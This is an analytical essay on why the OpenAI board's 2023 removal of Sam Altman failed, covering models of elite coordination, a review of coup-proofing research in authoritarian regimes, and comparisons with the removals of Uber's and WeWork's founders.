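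One person's small change of mind has moved the count from one to nine. An outsider could not have predicted this, because the ten managers looked almost the same the day before. Apparent devotion to a leader may be shallow, but a board can't safely assume that it is.

### Why elites let a leader's power grow

Managers and directors could in principle act before a leader becomes so hard to oppose. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the political scientist Milan Svolik studies why a ruler's allies seldom do. He models a dictator who can use the office to take power from the ruling coalition, which can try to deter this by threatening a coup. But a coup may fail, with terrible results for the plotters, and allies often cannot tell whether the ruler has broken the power-sharing bargain. So they let small or doubtful moves pass, and each one makes the ruler stronger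 and the allies' next threat less believable. A "contested" dictatorship, in which the allies could still unseat the ruler, may then become an "established" one, in which they no longer have a credible threat.

Invented numbers can illustrate the ratchet. Suppose the directors lose 3 points each time they let the leader take some of their power, 10 if they try to remove the leader and fail, and none if they succeed. If *s* is the chance of success, they lose 10(1 − *s*) points on average by trying, which is less than 3 only when *s* is above 0.7. At 0.8 they would act. But suppose they aren't sure the leader has misled them, so they give the leader the benefit of the doubt, and *s* falls to 0.6. If the leader then does the same thing again, they would lose 4 points on average by trying and 3 by tolerating it. They therefore tolerate it, even though they now know what the leader is doing.

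Svolik's work partly supports the view that loyalty outweighs law. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that legislatures and parties can help a dictator and his allies share power, but only when the allies could credibly rebel, so formal institutions are not enough by themselves. However, they also argue that the credibility of this threat depends on the allies' political opportunities and not on their coordinating on a shared belief, which conflicts with a theory based purely on expectations. Opportunities and expectations may matter most at different moments. OpenAI's directors acted only after departures had reduced the number of votes needed for a majority to four, which gave them an opportunity. The staff's expectations became decisive afterward.

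### How well the model fits OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever's reversal fits best. He said in court that he signed the employees' letter to keep the company from being destroyed, which has nothing to do with whether Altman had been honest. Officers in Singh's research gave a similar reason, saying they wanted to spare their country a civil war. Mira Murati's conduct also fits if Helen Toner was right that Murati was waiting to see who would win.

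The directors also did nearly the opposite of what Singh would advise. Their statement gave staff little reason to think the matter was closed, and the interim chief executive they named had not committed to their side. Satya Nadella's post two days later was much closer to a good broadcast. He wrote publicly under his own name, had billions of dollars at stake, and told employees where Altman was going. The employee letter then worked like a broadcast to an army, since anyone who read it could see how many colleagues had already signed.

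Other facts are evidence against the model. Several people resigned on the first day, when nobody could have known which side would win. Kuran's account allows for a few people who act regardless of what others do. But enough other employees offered to quit early on to suggest that much of the staff simply wanted Altman back.

The number of signatures, the most commonly cited evidence, tells us very little about why employees signed. They may have feared being left on the losing side, admired Altman, been angry at the directors or worried about the share sale. The rise in signatures after the first day may reflect only the time it took to reach everyone, although it looks like a cascade.

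Microsoft's job offer makes the coordination model less necessary. Suppose an employee expected to gain 5 by following Altman to Microsoft if the board won, and 3 by staying at a weakened OpenAI. Siding with Altman would then be better whoever won, so the choice would not depend on *p*. Coordination would still matter somewhat, since a job at Microsoft was worth more if one's colleagues came too.

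Another rival explanation concerns promises. Erica De Bruin compared sixteen coup attempts against rulers who had set up separate armed forces as a counterweight to the army. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that she found commitment problems much more prominent than coordination problems. The counterweight forces resisted because they expected a new regime to disband them, and plotters could not credibly promise otherwise. OpenAI's employees may have had a similar worry. Directors who had just dismissed the chief executive without warning could not easily assure them that the company would keep growing or that the share sale would go ahead. In the manager's example, such doubt would lower the 6 she gets from winning with the board, so she might oppose the board even while expecting it to win.

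On preference falsification, there is good evidence that Sutskever and Murati complained privately, but hardly any evidence about the other 700 or so signatories. Some of them may have wanted Altman gone, but nobody has shown that many did.

### What the model would have predicted

A theory of self-fulfilling expectations can seem to explain any outcome, because whether the leader returns or stays out, its proponents can say that people expected it. This objection is fair unless the theory rules out some outcomes in advance.

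At noon on Friday, November 17, a well-informed observer could have known that the directors had prepared almost nobody and published no evidence. The observer could also have known that Altman was free to speak to anyone, and that the directors had little means of punishing those who sided with him. The observer could not have used the model to predict the winner with confidence, because staff with these incentives can settle on either side. Someone who looked only at success rates by rank might even have expected the board to win, since insiders at the top usually do.

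But the model would have supported three narrower forecasts. Support would tip heavily toward one side within days. It would tip after prominent people took sides in public, whether or not anyone learned more about Altman's conduct. And the board's position would become very weak if the successor it had named did not quickly and openly claim the job.

The first forecast came true, but it would also have come true if nine in ten employees had sincerely supported Altman from the start. The second is harder to judge. Microsoft's public offer clearly mattered to the signatories, who cited it, but Murati and Altman were already discussing a letter around the time Nadella announced it. The evidence for the third is stronger, since Murati was trying to rehire Altman within two days and the directors had to replace her.

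Evidence against the model would have included a staff that stayed evenly divided for weeks, or a large group that kept signing, at some personal sacrifice, for a side everyone expected to lose. The most informative test would be a secret ballot held alongside a public letter. If people sign because they fear ending up on the losing side, the leader should get noticeably less support in the ballot than in the letter. If support is the same in both, the signatories probably meant what they signed.

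## What coup-proofing research found about how rulers prevent removal

Rulers can influence in advance what their officers will do in a crisis. They can set up a second army near the capital, dismiss able rivals, promote people who depend on them, pay soldiers well, and make it hard for commanders to talk to one another. Political scientists have tested several of these methods using data from more than a hundred countries. Some seem to make soldiers less willing to attempt a coup, while others do little to discourage attempts but make them more likely to fail.

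### How three Middle Eastern regimes stopped having coups

Arab states had fifty-five coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there in 1970, and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979. Both were still in office when Quinlivan compared their regimes with Saudi Arabia's in 1999.

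The three regimes shared five practices. They gave the most sensitive posts to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the same sect. They also built a second army, had several security agencies watch the regular army and one another, trained regular officers in technical skills, and funded all of this.

Quinlivan uses Syria to show why a ruler cannot rely on trusted kin alone. Asad's religious community, the Alawites, made up 12 percent of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 for every 1,000 Syrians. Keeping order by force can take as many as 20 per 1,000, as it did in Northern Ireland. A small community can barely police a country, and it cannot also fill an army large enough for a foreign war. The ruler therefore has to arm people he does not trust and needs a second force to protect him from them.

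Quinlivan argues that technical training helps prevent coups because it makes officers more cautious, even though skill ought to make a coup easier. A well-trained officer knows how much force it would take to beat the ruler's guards, so he wants more units in the plot. Recruiting them requires more conversations, any of which could give the plot away.

Security agencies have to watch one another because a single agency can itself threaten the ruler. In June 1973 Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the government. The regime then created more agencies and kept reorganizing them.

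All three regimes had survived, so they are limited evidence that coup-proofing works. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana also set up a separate guard force, but soldiers overthrew him in 1966. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a later study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, confirms that coups became rarer. But it concludes that coup-proofing mainly gave rulers more time, and that the underlying risk of a coup stayed high even for those who had held power for many years.

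### Counterbalancing: a second force with a reason to fight

The organizers of a coup need the troops near the capital to join them or stay in their barracks. Counterbalancing gives the ruler a force that may resist the coup instead. Quinlivan notes that this force must be close enough, loyal enough and well enough armed to fight anyone who tries to seize the seat of government, but it does not have to be able to win a civil war.

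Erica De Bruin has tested most thoroughly whether counterbalancing works. She used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, press reports and other sources to trace the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (*6+1 Questions*, 2021). Her records cover who supervised, staffed and equipped each force and where it was based, so she could identify the forces capable of resisting the army. She also included rulers who counterbalanced and fell anyway.

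*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that counterbalancing, in which a ruler maintains a second armed force to check the regular military, made coup attempts less likely to succeed but not less frequent. Twelve of the sixteen attempts De Bruin compared failed, and the second force's fear of being disbanded mattered more than any difficulty the forces had in plotting together.

This suggests that a second force protects a ruler only if it would be worse off without him. Iraq's security services were an extreme case because they had taken part in so many of the regime's crimes that they could not safely change sides. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. Quinlivan concludes that an offer of survival would weaken support for such a regime more than a threat of destruction would.

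De Bruin's result could be misleading if rulers with weak armies were the ones who counterbalanced. But she found that the army's strength was only weakly related to either counterbalancing or whether coups succeeded, according to The Strategy Bridge.

Jonathan Powell's doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), estimated how large the effect might be, using data on 151 states from 1962 to 2008. Powell, who helped compile the Powell and Thyne (2011) coup dataset, measured counterbalancing in three ways. For each measure, he compared a state at the 20th percentile with one at the 80th.

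| Measure of counterbalancing | Estimated effect on a coup's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Number of separate ground forces | Falls from 77 to 22 percent |
| Index combining the number and size of rival forces | Falls from 69 to 36 percent |
| Paramilitary troops as a share of all troops | Falls by 31 percent |

These effects are large, but the evidence for them is thin. All three are statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and the estimate for the combined index rests on 83 cases. None of the three measures had a clear effect on the number of coup attempts.

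Other studies disagree, including one of Powell's own. His journal article of the same year, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, covers 1961 to 2000 and concludes that counterbalancing deters coups. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, reports that the relative size of the paramilitary forces mattered in the article but their number did not. In the dissertation, the number of forces had the largest effect. The same review cites work by Böhmelt and Pilster that found that counterbalancing had no effect on whether coups succeeded, and that attempts were least likely when counterbalancing was moderate. Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book, shares her doubts that counterbalancing deters attempts, and wanted to see whether her result on success would hold with other measures. De Bruin's data are the most detailed, so her finding that counterbalancing helps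 to defeat coups is probably right, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### How a second force can make things worse

Soldiers notice when a ruler builds a force to fight them, and De Bruin found that a coup attempt became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new security force. The type of force seems to matter. New popular militias and intelligence services were followed by more attempts, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no clear effect. Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. The rulers of Sierra Leone and Cuba created militarized police and survived, and Mali's ruler created a militia and fell. But Ghana's Nkrumah was overthrown after creating a presidential guard, which the statistics suggest is one of the safer choices.

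De Bruin thinks the new forces provoke coup attempts, but she acknowledges that the evidence cannot rule out another explanation, that rulers create new forces because they already sense a coup coming.

A second armed force also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war, because there are then two sides that can fight. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into civil war.

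Counterbalancing can also encourage rebellion outside the army. Powell (2017) argues that this depends on how much the ruler fears a coup. A ruler who feels safe can send his best troops to put down an uprising in the provinces, but one who expects a coup keeps them in the capital, which gives the rebels time to organize. In his earlier dissertation, Powell found that authoritarian rulers were more likely to face an insurgency when they counterbalanced heavily and the risk of a coup was also high.

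The second force may also try to take power itself. Asad gave command of Syria's Defense Companies, which guarded Damascus, to his brother Rifaat. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat meant to replace him. Asad kept power because he had other elite units to counter Rifaat's. He brought them into the capital in February 1984, and they faced Rifaat's troops for more than a month before Rifaat backed down. Asad later sent his brother abroad, shrank the Defense Companies and cut their soldiers' pay to the ordinary rate.

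### Purges, and why rulers wait until they feel safe

A purge removes people who could lead a coup or recruit others into one, but those people may act first. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Officers loyal to Musharraf refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours the army had arrested Sharif and taken over the government.

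Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed, not when they are most afraid, and uses a simple model to show why.

Let *p* be the chance that a coup would succeed today, and *r* the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler did nothing. A purge of size *c* takes time to work, so it leaves today's chance at *p* but lowers the later one to *r*/(1 + *c*). The officers see the purge and choose whether to strike now or wait. If the prize is the same either way, they wait as long as *r*/(1 + *c*) is at least *p*. The largest purge they will tolerate is therefore *c* = *r*/*p* − 1.

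Suppose a coup has a 20 percent chance of succeeding today and, without a purge, would have a 50 percent chance next year. The largest purge the officers would tolerate is then 0.5/0.2 − 1, or 1.5, which cuts next year's chance to 0.5/2.5, or 20 percent. They tolerate it because they expect to recover, and the ruler makes it just large enough to cancel the recovery. The purge also saves the ruler money. If a successful coup is worth 90 percent of the state's resources to the officers, keeping them loyal next year would take 45 percent without the purge but 18 percent with it. If a coup instead had a 60 percent chance today and a 50 percent chance next year, the officers would not tolerate any purge and would do best to attempt a coup immediately.

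To test this, Sudduth used news reports on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 and found purges of officers or security chiefs in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years. Just after a successful coup should be a good time to purge, because the coup has shown everyone that enough armed men support the new ruler. Rulers who came to power in coups faced a lower risk of being overthrown in their first three years or so. They were also more likely than other rulers to purge in roughly their first six years, even when Sudduth excluded purges of people tied to the old government. Rulers who took office in other ways purged least at the start, when their risk of a coup was highest. In general, purges became more likely when the risk fell below its usual level for the country.

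These purges could be partly a cause of low coup risk rather than a result of it, since a ruler who has just removed his rivals is harder to overthrow. The model assumes that purges take time to work, but Pakistan's officers reacted in less than a day, and a ruler who got through that day might be safer almost immediately.

Rulers may get a similar opportunity when a coup against them fails. After the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey's President Erdoğan purged the army and the public service. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) applies this idea about timing to counterbalancing, examining how failed coups affect rulers' ability to divide their forces without provoking retaliation.

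Rulers also appear to choose their targets strategically. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, found that dictators were more likely to purge members of the regime's first generation of elites, who have useful connections and do not owe their position entirely to the ruler.

It is much less certain that purges prevent coups. Sudduth's review cites research by Philip Roessler showing that purges reduced coup attempts in sub-Saharan Africa. Powell's dissertation found no clear effect worldwide, but its measures were crude. One was any fall in the number of soldiers, which would count the cuts after the Cold War as purges. The other was a fall in an ethnic group's share of political power. Purging an ethnic group can also provoke a coup. Kenya's President Daniel arap Moi filled the army with fellow Kalenjin, and in 1982 members of the still mostly Luo and Kikuyu air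 force attempted a coup.

Researchers disagree on what counts as a purge. The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* explains that some count only jailings and killings, while others include dismissals and demotions. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, add that dictators also move people around for mundane reasons, as any manager does. Counting every dismissal as a purge therefore makes rulers look more calculating than they are.

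### Why a threatened ruler prefers weaker subordinates

A ruler who has removed able rivals still has to fill their posts. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) explains why he may deliberately choose mediocre people. The explanation assumes only that able people are better judges of whether a plot will work, so it holds even if they are no more ambitious and no less honest than mediocre ones.

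An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. A plotter asks the ruler's chief minister for help. Half of all plots are strong and succeed 80 percent of the time, and the other half are weak and succeed 10 percent of the time. The minister gains 4 by joining a plot that succeeds, loses 10 by joining one that fails, and gets nothing by staying loyal.

1. An able minister can tell the two kinds of plot apart. Joining a strong one is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10, or 1.2, so he joins. Joining a weak one is worth −8.6, so he stays loyal.
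2. A mediocre minister cannot tell them apart and sees only an average chance of 45 percent. Joining is worth 0.45 × 4 − 0.55 × 10, or −3.7, so he always stays loyal.
3. The able minister therefore joins half of the plots he hears about, and 80 percent of those succeed. The ruler falls in 40 percent of the years in which a plotter approaches the minister.
4. Ability is also useful to the ruler. Suppose an able minister lowers the yearly risk of losing power in other ways, such as a lost war, by 5 percentage points. He is then worth having only if plotters approach him in fewer than one year in eight, because 40 percent of one-eighth is 5 percent.

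A ruler can safely appoint able ministers only when his hold on power is secure. The trade-off between ability and safety is worst for a ruler who faces both plotters at home and enemies abroad, because he most needs able ministers when they are most dangerous to him.

Direct tests are scarce, but the history of Iraq fits the argument well. Saddam promoted officers mainly for loyalty and sometimes punished competent ones, and the army performed badly against Iran. In March 1987, he and his commanders considered that they might lose the war. The regime then greatly expanded the Republican Guard, its elite second army, and moved many capable officers into it. Saddam tolerated more capable officers once defeat became a more pressing danger than a coup. According to research summarized in Sudduth's review, North Vietnam's leaders had much less fear of a coup during their own war, and they relaxed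 political control of the army.

### Paying the army

Paying soldiers affects their willingness to rebel more than their ability to do so. Powell's dissertation finds that the yearly chance of a coup attempt falls from 3.3 percent in states at the 20th percentile of military spending per soldier to 1.9 percent in states at the 80th. A similar increase in armored vehicles per soldier reduces the chance by 31 percent. Spending per soldier includes training and equipment as well as pay.

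Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), raised spending per soldier from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975. He also more than doubled the size of the army, so total spending grew almost fivefold. The spending protected him from the army but did little to improve its ability to fight.

In his dissertation, Powell found that higher spending per soldier made coups less likely to succeed. Sudduth's review describes the consensus as the opposite, that better-funded soldiers carry out coups more effectively, and cites Powell's article in support. Powell suggests in the dissertation that well-paid soldiers outside the plot have a reason to resist it, which resembles De Bruin's explanation for counterbalancing. High spending per soldier may also simply be a sign of a rich and stable state. Powell found that national income had no clear effect on coup attempts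 once he accounted for military spending, but the two are hard to separate.

How a ruler can best spend money to prevent a coup depends on who is likely to rebel. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied the Middle East and North Africa and found that counterbalancing and defense spending worked better against coups by senior officers, while social spending worked better against coups by junior officers, whose lives are closer to those of ordinary citizens.

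Payments are hard to stop once they have begun. An army that expects its payments to be cut has a reason to stage a coup first, and officers may act even if they are wrong about the cut. Côte d'Ivoire's government kept its army content and avoided a coup for three decades, but it never built stronger civilian control over the soldiers, who overthrew it in 1999. Rulers with less cash can hand out privileges instead. In Syria these included import licenses and a tolerated share of the smuggling from Lebanon, which gave security officials an income they would lose if the regime fell.

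### Keeping officers apart

Rulers can also try to stop officers from learning each other's views. They move commanders often, so that none builds a personal following, and they limit joint training and contact between branches. Some minimize communication with the top. Asad mostly telephoned his subordinates himself and allowed only three or four security chiefs to call him.

Isolating commanders from one another should in theory be very effective, because a coup depends on what officers expect one another to do. The evidence comes mostly from case studies of long-serving rulers such as Saddam and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, who also used several other methods, so nobody can say how much the isolation contributed. De Bruin's sixteen cases are a reason not to expect too much from it, but she studied barriers between separate forces, and isolating the commanders within one army might matter more.

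The harm to fighting ability is clearer. Units that have never trained together fight badly together. Pilster and Böhmelt studied battles between 1965 and 1999 and found that the more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each defender it killed. Some of the damage comes from the second army. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Syria gave most of its new Soviet tanks to the guards and reserve divisions, so the troops who made the first assault had older ones. Egypt gave its new tanks to the units that would lead the attack. The Iraqi army's chief of staff said the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

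Rulers can make up for some of this weakness. Sudduth's review cites a study of the years 1970 to 2001 that found that coup-proofed states turned to alliances and weapons of mass destruction. A coup-proofed ruler may also face little harm at home after a bad defeat, because nobody is left who can punish him.

### When the ruler controls everything

Over time these methods can lead to personal rule, in which one person controls appointments, the security services and policy, and the elite can no longer hold them to account. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz argue that this happens most easily when the group that brought the ruler to power is divided. The ruler can then bargain with each faction separately and use one against another, whereas a united group could threaten to remove him if he took too much. In *Purging Civilian Elite*, Sudduth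 (writing as Koga) put the share of autocracies under personal rule at around 40 percent.

Personal rule changes the kind of threat a ruler faces, but does not necessarily make him safe. PoliSciData summarizes a 2022 study by Chin, Escribà-Folch, Song and Wright that covers all autocracies from 1946 to 2010. Where rulers had little personal power, elites tended to replace them in "insider coups" that left the regime in place. Where rulers had moderate personal power, elites turned to coups that overthrew the whole regime. Where personal power was greatest, even a well-organized coup was too risky, and rivals relied increasingly on assassination.

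### Why simple comparisons mislead

Rulers who fear a coup are more likely to protect themselves against one, so simply comparing rulers who coup-proof with those who don't is misleading. The risk can vary widely between states. Powell estimates that a state that had a coup last year has a 38 percent chance of an attempt this year, compared with about 5 percent for a state that has gone ten years without a coup.

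In the invented example below, a palace guard always cuts the risk of a coup attempt by a third, from 30 to 20 percent for threatened rulers and from 6 to 4 percent for secure ones. Most threatened rulers build a guard, and most secure ones do not.

| | With a guard | Without a guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 threatened rulers | 180 attempts against 900 rulers | 30 attempts against 100 rulers |
| 1,000 secure rulers | 4 attempts against 100 rulers | 54 attempts against 900 rulers |
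| All rulers | 184 attempts against 1,000 rulers | 84 attempts against 1,000 rulers |

Rulers with guards face more than twice as many coup attempts as rulers without them, even though having a guard makes a ruler safer. This could be one reason studies so often fail to find that counterbalancing deters coups.

For purges, the error may be in the opposite direction. If Sudduth is right that rulers purge when they are already fairly safe, simply comparing rulers who purge with those who don't will make purges look safer and more effective than they are. A frightened ruler who copied a secure one could provoke the coup he wanted to prevent.

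Success rates can hide the effect of coup-proofing, because researchers only see the coups that were attempted. Zhu (2024), in *Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts*, stresses that plotters do not act without some assurance of success. Suppose ten groups are each plotting against a different ruler, with a 60 percent chance of success. If all ten act, six rulers fall on average. If guards would cut the chance to 20 percent for five of the groups, and those five give up, the other five act and three rulers fall on average. The success rate is still 60 percent, so the guards appear to have had no effect, although they saved three rulers.

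Powell's dissertation tries to deal with this by jointly estimating the chance of a coup attempt and the chance that the attempt succeeds. This is better than looking at success rates alone. But the method works best when some factor affects the decision to attempt a coup without affecting the outcome. Powell uses nearly the same factors for both, so his correction depends heavily on the mathematical form he assumed.

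The table gives the most likely effect of each method on the evidence so far.

| Method | Effect on attempts | Effect on success | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterbalancing | Unclear overall; more attempts in the year after a ruler creates a new force | Probably lower | Greater risk of civil war; the best troops stay near the capital |
| Purges | Fewer in sub-Saharan Africa; no clear effect worldwide | No clear effect | Can trigger a coup; the ruler loses able people |
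| Promoting weaker loyalists | Fewer in theory; few direct tests | Few direct tests | Poor leadership, especially in war |
| Payments | Fewer | Disputed | Expensive, and dangerous to cut |
| Barriers to communication | Probably fewer, from case studies | Probably lower, from case studies | Units cannot fight well together |

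## The view that boards lose because they prepare badly

Sam Altman had few of the protections that long-serving rulers build. He owned no shares in OpenAI, and he and Greg Brockman held only two of the six board votes. Some observers therefore think the directors could have kept him from returning.

### What the critics fault

thezvi wrote during the crisis that the removal was "insufficiently considered and planned". Either the directors had good reasons and needed to share them, the blogger argued, or they had none. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, was gentler. He thought dismissing Altman was the wrong choice but not an unreasonable one, and that even a correct dismissal would have required a convincing explanation to staff and other stakeholders. Satya Nadella called the attempt "amateur city" in court, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam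 Altman from OpenAI*. Without an explanation, he supplied his own, and told the jury he had assumed "some jealousies or communications" problem, as The American Bazaar reports.

A critic of how the board removed Altman can still think the directors were right to act. Wade and Bach (2023), of the business school IMD, called the directors clumsy but said they were right to intervene if they truly believed Altman was steering OpenAI too far from its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

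The best argument that the directors could have won is that some of the people they lost could have been persuaded to support them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed the employee letter. She told the jury she had feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. A board with a believable plan for holding the company together might have kept her support. Sutskever's memo also suggested people for the directors to talk to, including Bob McGrew, a senior research executive whose name later appeared seventh on the letter. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether anyone had talked to them.

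Altman may have been undecided at first. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, recounts that he responded to the news by asking how he could help. Altman has said he was going to accept the dismissal until others fought back. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, doubts this, because Altman flew home the same day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Any chance the directors had to settle with him lasted a few hours.

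### Why the directors acted secretly and fast

Helen Toner gave the fullest defense of the secrecy in a 2024 podcast interview. She said the directors had discussed the dismissal for weeks but told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they believed Altman would fight them if he got any hint of it. Tasha McCauley's testimony gives this some support. She said that after the dismissal, she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about an "evil coup".

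The directors also had reason to hurry, because if an ally of Altman replaced Toner, the other three would be one vote short of a majority. Toner said that after she published a paper criticizing OpenAI, Altman began misleading other directors to get her off the board. Altman has denied trying to deceive the board, but Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported Toner's departure.

The directors' reasons were hard to put in a press release because they concerned a pattern of behavior. Toner said in the podcast that Altman could always explain a single incident. The directors' lawyers had also advised them to say little. Toner later said that a lawyer for the company tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

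The fear of warning Altman explains what the directors did before noon on Friday. It cannot explain their silence afterward, when he already knew.

### The trade-off between secrecy and support

A board gains supporters by consulting staff and investors before a dismissal, but anyone it consults may warn the leader. If it consults nobody, it keeps the advantage of surprise but then has to win over staff and investors who are as surprised as the leader.

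Whether directors should consult others before dismissing a leader depends on how much each person helps and how likely each is to warn the leader. As an invented example, suppose a dismissal has a 10 percent chance of holding if the directors consult nobody, and each person they consult adds 16 percentage points. Each person also has a 10 percent chance of warning the leader, who always wins if warned. If the directors consult five people, the chance that nobody warns the leader is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, and the dismissal then holds 90 percent of the time. The overall chance is about 53 percent, so consulting five people is much better than consulting nobody.

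If each person instead has a 30 percent chance of warning the leader, the directors do best by consulting only two. Their overall chance of success is 0.7² × 0.42, or about 21 percent, and it falls to 15 percent if they consult five.

Toner evidently thought the risk of a leak was high, but it seems to have been low among people with their own complaints about Altman. Sutskever and Mira Murati had long talked about removing him, and the directors had discussed it for weeks, without his finding out. Murati apparently kept the secret on Thursday night as well. The risk was probably higher with investors who had backed Altman. This suggests that the board could have consulted people in stages, giving the executives who had complained weeks of notice, the main investor an hour or two, and the staff a full explanation as soon as Altman knew.

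### What each step would have gained and risked

The directors had specific incidents they could have described in writing. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account by the reporter Keach Hagey, lists several. Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned it had approved only one. He did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

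A two-page statement like this would have given employees something to weigh against their regard for Altman, and the directors could have drafted it in secret. But Altman would have answered each point, and the directors had checked little of Sutskever's evidence with the other people involved. Using Murati's screenshots would have exposed her. The first two incidents also concerned Microsoft, so publishing them might have antagonized the investor the directors most needed to keep calm.

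The board lacked a committed successor. Field reports that, according to Toner's testimony, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the directors could "legitimize" their decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would have legitimized it, so each side was waiting for the other.

The directors could have asked Murati for a firm commitment before they signed anything. If she had agreed, a manager the staff knew could have told them on Friday afternoon that she shared the directors' concerns. If she had refused, the directors would have learned that they were not ready, though one more person would have known the plan. An outsider would have been a poor substitute. Murati described Emmett Shear to Altman as "rando twitch guy", and few employees are likely to have known him better. When Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, the company avoided a gap by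 naming its finance chief as interim chief executive in the same announcement.

**Early word to Microsoft.** Nadella testified that he had been very worried about employees leaving en masse, which would have hurt both companies. If that was his main concern, he might have accepted Altman's removal as long as the researchers stayed. If the directors had given him a day's notice, they could have made that case before he offered Altman a job, but he might also have called Altman at once. A call an hour or two ahead, with Murati on the line, would have risked less, but it would have worked only if she had already committed.

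Adding people who had dismissed a chief executive before could have helped the inexperienced board, but it probably could not have filled its three empty seats this way in 2023. The directors who removed Altman had a majority only because those seats were empty, and they would have had to agree on new members with Altman and Brockman. McCauley testified that when the board had earlier considered Bret Taylor for a seat, she worried that he was too deferential to Altman.

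The directors could have explained themselves while the staff were still deciding what to do. In Hagey's account, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. Altman had already been removed, so a written answer that weekend would not have spoiled the surprise, and the only risk was legal. It might still have failed, since Murati said the directors had taken her through all their reasons, and she kept working for Altman's return.

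Thrive Capital, the venture firm behind the planned purchase of employees' shares, put the deal on hold within hours of Altman's dismissal and suggested that it would go ahead only if he came back. If the board had waited a few weeks, the employees would already have had their money. But the directors who wanted to dismiss him might have lost their majority by then, and the buyers could have complained that the board let them invest while hiding its plan.

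The directors could have prepared a written explanation and tested Murati's commitment without giving up much secrecy. Those omissions are the hardest to defend.

### Two founders who stayed out

Travis Kalanick of the ride-hailing company Uber and Adam Neumann of the office-rental company WeWork were both powerful founders, and both removals held.

| | Uber, 2017 | WeWork, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who led the removal | Five investors, headed by the venture firm Benchmark | SoftBank, the largest investor, and some of the directors |
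| What they controlled | About 40 percent of the votes | The money WeWork needed to survive, but not a majority of votes |
| What the founder controlled | About 16 percent of the votes, and the right to fill three board seats | A majority of the votes |
| How staff reacted | More than 1,000 of about 12,000 signed a petition for his return | No large campaign for his return |
| How long it took | Hours from the demand to his resignation | About a week from the postponed stock market listing to his resignation |

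Kalanick was already in a weak position when the investors acted. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, had published an account of sexual harassment at Uber. The board hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate, and adopted his recommendations in June. Kalanick, whose mother had just died in an accident, then went on leave. A week later two Benchmark partners met him in Chicago and gave him a letter demanding that he resign. He consulted at least one director and agreed that day.

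The investors had no successor ready. A group of 14 executives ran Uber for two months until the board chose Dara Khosrowshahi, who had led the travel company Expedia. Kalanick kept his board seat. Benchmark sued him in August over his right to appoint directors, and in September he filled two seats without consulting the rest of the board. The contest over control ended only in January 2018, when SoftBank completed a large investment in Uber and a new rule gave every share one vote.

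Neumann could have outvoted his opponents. But WeWork's prospectus had shown investors large losses and conflicts of interest, such as his leasing the company buildings he partly owned. The company's likely value fell from $47 billion to a fraction of that, and without a listing WeWork was running out of cash. He agreed to step down on September 24, and two senior executives became joint chief executives the same day. In October SoftBank arranged a rescue under which Neumann gave up his voting control and his board seat in return for a package worth up to $1.7 billion. Employees were angry about the payout, especially once the company cut some 2,400 jobs. WeWork kept operating after he left but did not thrive, and it went bankrupt in 2023. Its losses, which began under Neumann, probably explain this more than his departure does.

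### Preparation or investor backing?

Uber does not fit the preparation view well. Its investors had written a letter and chosen when to act, and the removal held even though they had nobody to run the company. Critics find the same failing, among others, in OpenAI's directors. WeWork's successors were ready, although SoftBank and the directors had only days to plan.

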